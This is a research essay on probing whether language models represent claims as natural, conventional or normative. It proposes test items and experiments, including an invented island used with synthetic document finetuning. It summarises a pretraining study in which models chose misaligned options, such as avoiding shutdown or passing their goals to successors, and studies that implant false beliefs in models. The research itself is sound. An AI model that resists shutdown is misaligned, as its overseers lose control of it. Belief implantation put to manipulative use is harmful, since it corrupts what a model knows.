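Even a selective probe shows only that the hidden states contain information about a claim's status. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the hidden states could in principle misrepresent the property.

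A probe's loss lets us estimate how much information a model's hidden states contain about whether a claim is natural, conventional or normative. If the three kinds are equally common, a claim's status carries 1.58 bits of information. If a probe's average loss on new claims is 0.40 bits, the hidden states contain at least 1.58 − 0.40 = 1.18 bits per claim about status. They may contain more, because a better probe could have a lower loss.

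Harding points out two complications in testing whether a model uses information by removing it. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the intervention has to make every plausible probe less certain, not just the one the researcher trained. The intervention should also leave other properties intact. After a researcher removes the information that "Bishops move diagonally" states a convention, the model should still identify the sentence as being about chess, but it should no longer reliably predict that the chess federation could change the rule.

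The possibility of error matters because representations are supposed to explain failures as well as successes. For example, if a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", the explanation might be that it took "waltzes" for a verb. *Use and usability* (2026) shows why information alone can't support such explanations. Somebody who puts on prism glasses may reach to the left for an object on the right. Her internal states still contain as much information about what she sees as before, so the amount of information gives no reason to call them wrong.

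*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. The criterion is still worth keeping for the status of claims, because researchers who apply it must say which property they are looking for. Suppose a model is trained only on the chronicles of the kingdom with the supposedly God-given king, and its hidden states group his authority with natural facts. The model is then wrong about the actual status of his authority but right about its treated status. Measuring the hidden states cannot show which of the two they represent unless the researcher has said what would count as an error.

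Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards, each a matter of degree, for an internal representation of truth that plays the role of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to status, they come to this:

- Accuracy requires test claims whose status is settled, such as the moves of chess pieces and the boiling point of water. This rules out testing whether a model is right about what makes cruelty wrong. It also leaves room for coincidences, since the settled conventional facts are often those on which countries visibly differ.
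- Coherence requires the same result when somebody rephrases a claim. Negation works differently for status and truth. "Bishops do not move diagonally" is false, but it is still a claim about the rules of chess. A truth probe should reverse its answer when "not" appears, while a status probe should keep it.
- Uniformity requires that one direction work for chess, money, grammar and games that the model has never read about.
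- Use requires that the representation guide the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this is hard to test for beliefs, because a true belief helps a liar as much as an honest speaker. For status the expected effects are more definite. Pushing the claim about bishops towards "natural" should make the model deny that a federation could change the rule, without making it doubt that the rule exists.

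### One sentence, several reasons

To apply these standards, researchers need claims that differ in status and in as little else as possible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman gave all versions of an event the same beginning and changed only the ending, so that a model reading left to right had the same context each time. To test status, researchers can do the reverse and keep the claim the same while changing the reason it holds. This is easier in English because "can't" may express a physical impossibility, a prohibition or a moral objection.

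In the following item on driving, every version ends with the sentence "Drivers can't take this bend at 60."

- Physical fact: "On this bend, tyres lose their grip at 50. The speed limit is 70, and children play a mile from the road. A visitor writes home:"
- Rule in force: "On this bend, tyres lose their grip at 90. The speed limit is 40, and children play a mile from the road. A visitor writes home:"
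- Report of the rule: "On this bend, tyres lose their grip at 90. The speed limit is 40, and children play a mile from the road. A visitor who finds the limit pointless writes home:"
- "Ought": "On this bend, tyres lose their grip at 90. The speed limit is 70, and children play a yard from the road. A visitor writes home:"

Tyres, limits and children appear in every version, so no topic word reveals the claim's status. Readers would presumably accept the last sentence in all four, so acceptance stays roughly constant. The model may still assign that sentence a higher probability after one context than after another, so researchers should measure these probabilities and discard items where they differ much.

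The rule and the visitor's report have the same status, since both are true only while the limit is in force. But the visitor finds the limit pointless and clearly doesn't endorse it. A model that mistakes reports for endorsements might treat the plain statement of the rule like the "ought" claim.

A probe could classify this item correctly just from whether the limit is below 60, so researchers would have to train it on some topics and test it on others. For instance, "Visitors can't swim in this lake in May" could be a natural, conventional or normative claim. It might hold because the lake is frozen, because a by-law forbids swimming, or because swimmers would frighten birds off their nests.

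The item also allows a test of use that works with base models. After the visitor's sentence, the text continues with "The next day, the council abolished every speed limit. Drivers". The researcher then compares the model's probabilities for "could now" and "still couldn't" as the next words. The table lists the expected results.

| What the model has learned | Probe on new topics | Versions in which the vote makes 60 acceptable |
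|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | No better than with shuffled labels | All or none |
| That some things are impossible and others forbidden | Separates the physical fact from the rest | Rule, report and "ought" |
| How people treat each kind of claim | Separates physical fact, rule and "ought" | Rule and report |
| What makes moral claims true | The same | The same |

The last two rows match because a realist and an error theorist would both expect people to write the same things about children playing near a road.

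Because the context in this design supplies the reason, a capable model could work out the answer from it without having learned anything about the status of real claims. A second set of items should have no context, such as "Cars need longer to stop on ice", "Cars stop at red lights" and "Drivers who hit somebody should stop and help". The wording of these claims differs, so researchers would have to match them as closely as they can for acceptance and sentence probability. Success on both sets would be hard to explain by wording alone or by reasoning from the context alone.

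### What counts as text alone

A base model that passed might still not have learned the distinction from text alone in the intended sense, because recent web text is likely to include conversations with chat assistants. A base model trained on those conversations indirectly picks up the effects of the assistants' post-training. Articles that assistants wrote and people published under their own names have the same effect and are harder to find.

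Ordinary text includes explicit discussions of ethics, so a model may know the distinction from an encyclopedia entry on Turiel's experiments rather than from how people apologise for bad manners. To test whether models can learn it from such indirect evidence, researchers would have to remove the explanations from the training text. They could also avoid the influence of AI assistants by training only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, although this would leave them with less text.

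*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that small parts of a training corpus can matter a great deal. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in what their training text contained about AI systems. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the web text. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

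The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and presented it with 4,174 situations, each with two options. One option was misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down or passing its own goals on to its successor. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of these. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
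|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without documents about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained unfiltered model chose the misaligned option in 34% of the situations with matching documents, compared with 9% for the post-trained model with good examples.

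There were about 2,800 documents of each type for every matching situation, so the model may largely have repeated stored answers there. But the fall from 40% to 6% in the other situations shows that it did more than that. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Bad examples made no difference in the other situations, and the unfiltered model had little preference to begin with, since random choices would give 50%. Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points.

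So changing about 1% of the pretraining text can change what a model later chooses. The study doesn't show whether such a change can teach a model to distinguish rules from physical facts, because every situation in it has a better and a worse option, and a model could choose between them using a single scale from good to bad. The study also can't show what human writing teaches, because post-trained models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote the synthetic documents.

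### Following checkpoints and removing cues

The easiest experiment needs no new training, because some developers publish checkpoints saved while training their base models. Researchers have already used these to find out when a model starts to separate improbable from impossible events, and could run the same kind of test with the bend and lake examples. If the cues in text teach the distinction, a model should first learn which words go with driving, and only later separate rules from physical facts on new topics. Its loss on phrases such as "until the council repealed it" should fall at about the time it starts to make that separation.

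If the separation appears in a model whose corpus contained no assistant transcripts, the claim that text cannot teach treated status is false. If no checkpoint beats the shuffled labels, even though the model has become good at predicting the phrases about repeal, then it has learned the cues topic by topic without a general category, as critics of the argument from traces expect. Neighbouring checkpoints can give very different results, so a single failure would be weak evidence.

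Even a clear sequence would show only that two things happened together. To find out whether models learn to tell the claims apart from particular cues, researchers would have to remove those cues and retrain. From one copy of the corpus they would delete sentences with explicit normative words, such as "ought", "wrong" and "rude". From another they would delete sentences about variation, which mention that a practice differs elsewhere or that somebody introduced or abolished it. Each trimmed corpus would need a control, made by randomly deleting the same number of sentences on the same topics. Including one on the full corpus, researchers would need five training runs. A run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI models, so five of that size would take about 100,000 hours.

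If the sentences about variation teach a model what a convention is, deleting them should reduce its ability to tell rules from physical facts more than deleting random sentences does. It should have little effect on the model's ability to tell physical facts from "oughts". A model that has never seen the word "wrong" can't complete a sentence with it, but the sentence about the bend avoids this problem because "can't" stays in every corpus.

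If a model lost the distinction after the cues were removed, that would be strong evidence that text can teach it, because the model must have been learning it from those sentences. If the distinction survived every deletion, the argument from traces would be weakened, at least in the form that relies on these cues. The model might still have used other cues. For example, people who never write "in other countries" may reveal what they think of a rule by how casually they break it.

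### Teaching invented facts

Adding facts that no other text mentions is a more precise method than deleting sentences from a huge corpus. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning. In this technique, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, and another model trains on them. In their main experiments, they trained a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages, usually for one false fact at a time.

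Many of the implanted facts behaved like real knowledge. A Qwen model taught that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice, but still chose 450°F. Facts that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

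Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how plausible they were, and not by status, and they name normative beliefs as a subject for further work. Their method could nevertheless serve to test status. Imagine documents about an island called Orvane, from which a base model learns three claims. The model then reads one of two announcements:

| Claim about Orvane | "All the islanders have agreed otherwise" | "New measurements show no such effect" |
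|---|---|---|
| Korrel sap turns black in sea water | Keep | Give up |
| A black scarf on the mast means that a boat is for sale | Give up | Keep |
| Waking a sleeping diver is wrong, because it makes divers ill | Keep | Give up |

The second announcement guards against a misleading result. Models may revise conventional facts more readily than natural ones whatever the reason given, just as most of the models in Fierro and colleagues' study more readily accepted new answers for facts that change over time. Let r(k, a) be the share of claims of kind k that the model gives up after announcement a. The quantity to look at is

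[r(conventional, agreement) − r(natural, agreement)] − [r(conventional, measurement) − r(natural, measurement)].

If a model gives up 80% of conventional claims and 35% of natural claims after an agreement is announced, the difference is 45 points. If it gives up 30% of conventional claims and 75% of natural claims after a measurement is announced, the difference is −45 points. Its score is the first difference minus the second, 45 − (−45) = 90 points. A model that gives up 80% of conventional claims and 40% of natural claims after either announcement scores 0.

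The documents should never state a claim's status. Half of the claims could appear with the usual traces of their status, such as a stranger who misreads the scarf and apologises, and the other half without them. If the model scored well only on the first half, that would mean it had learned the status of those claims from the traces. If it scored well on both halves, that would mean it had recognised the kind of claim from what it already knew, for example that flags and scarves get their meaning from the people who use them.

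An experiment should also distinguish a model that believes the announcement from one that only plays along. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, faced this problem when they tried to make a single model believe any fact placed between certain tags in its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the model's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Before training, the model often went along with the false facts too, but it almost always mentioned where they came from.

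Researchers working with Orvane could use this measure. They could have the model write a guide for buyers and see which signal appears in it, instead of asking whether the scarf still means that a boat is for sale. They should not use the trained model, because Sutradhar and Roger trained it to accept whatever the tags contain, including claims that contradict well-established knowledge. Such a model might agree that a vote had changed the chemistry of korrel sap.

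Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model wrote. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt raised the count well above its usual level. The same measurement might show whether a base model represents the fact that an agreement can't change the sap, even if it writes as if the islanders were right.

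Suppose a base model trained on human text stopped treating only the scarf claim as true after the islanders' agreement, and the same pattern held for many invented conventions on mixed topics. It would then be hard to maintain that text cannot teach how people treat conventions. If the model dropped the sap and scarf claims equally often, or sorted claims by whether they concerned chemistry or trade, the argument from traces would have failed where it should have been easiest to confirm. The diver claim also tests whether the model has learned the grounds for a verdict. A model that still judges it wrong to wake divers after being told that waking them harms nobody has learned that the islanders' agreement doesn't matter, but not why people objected.
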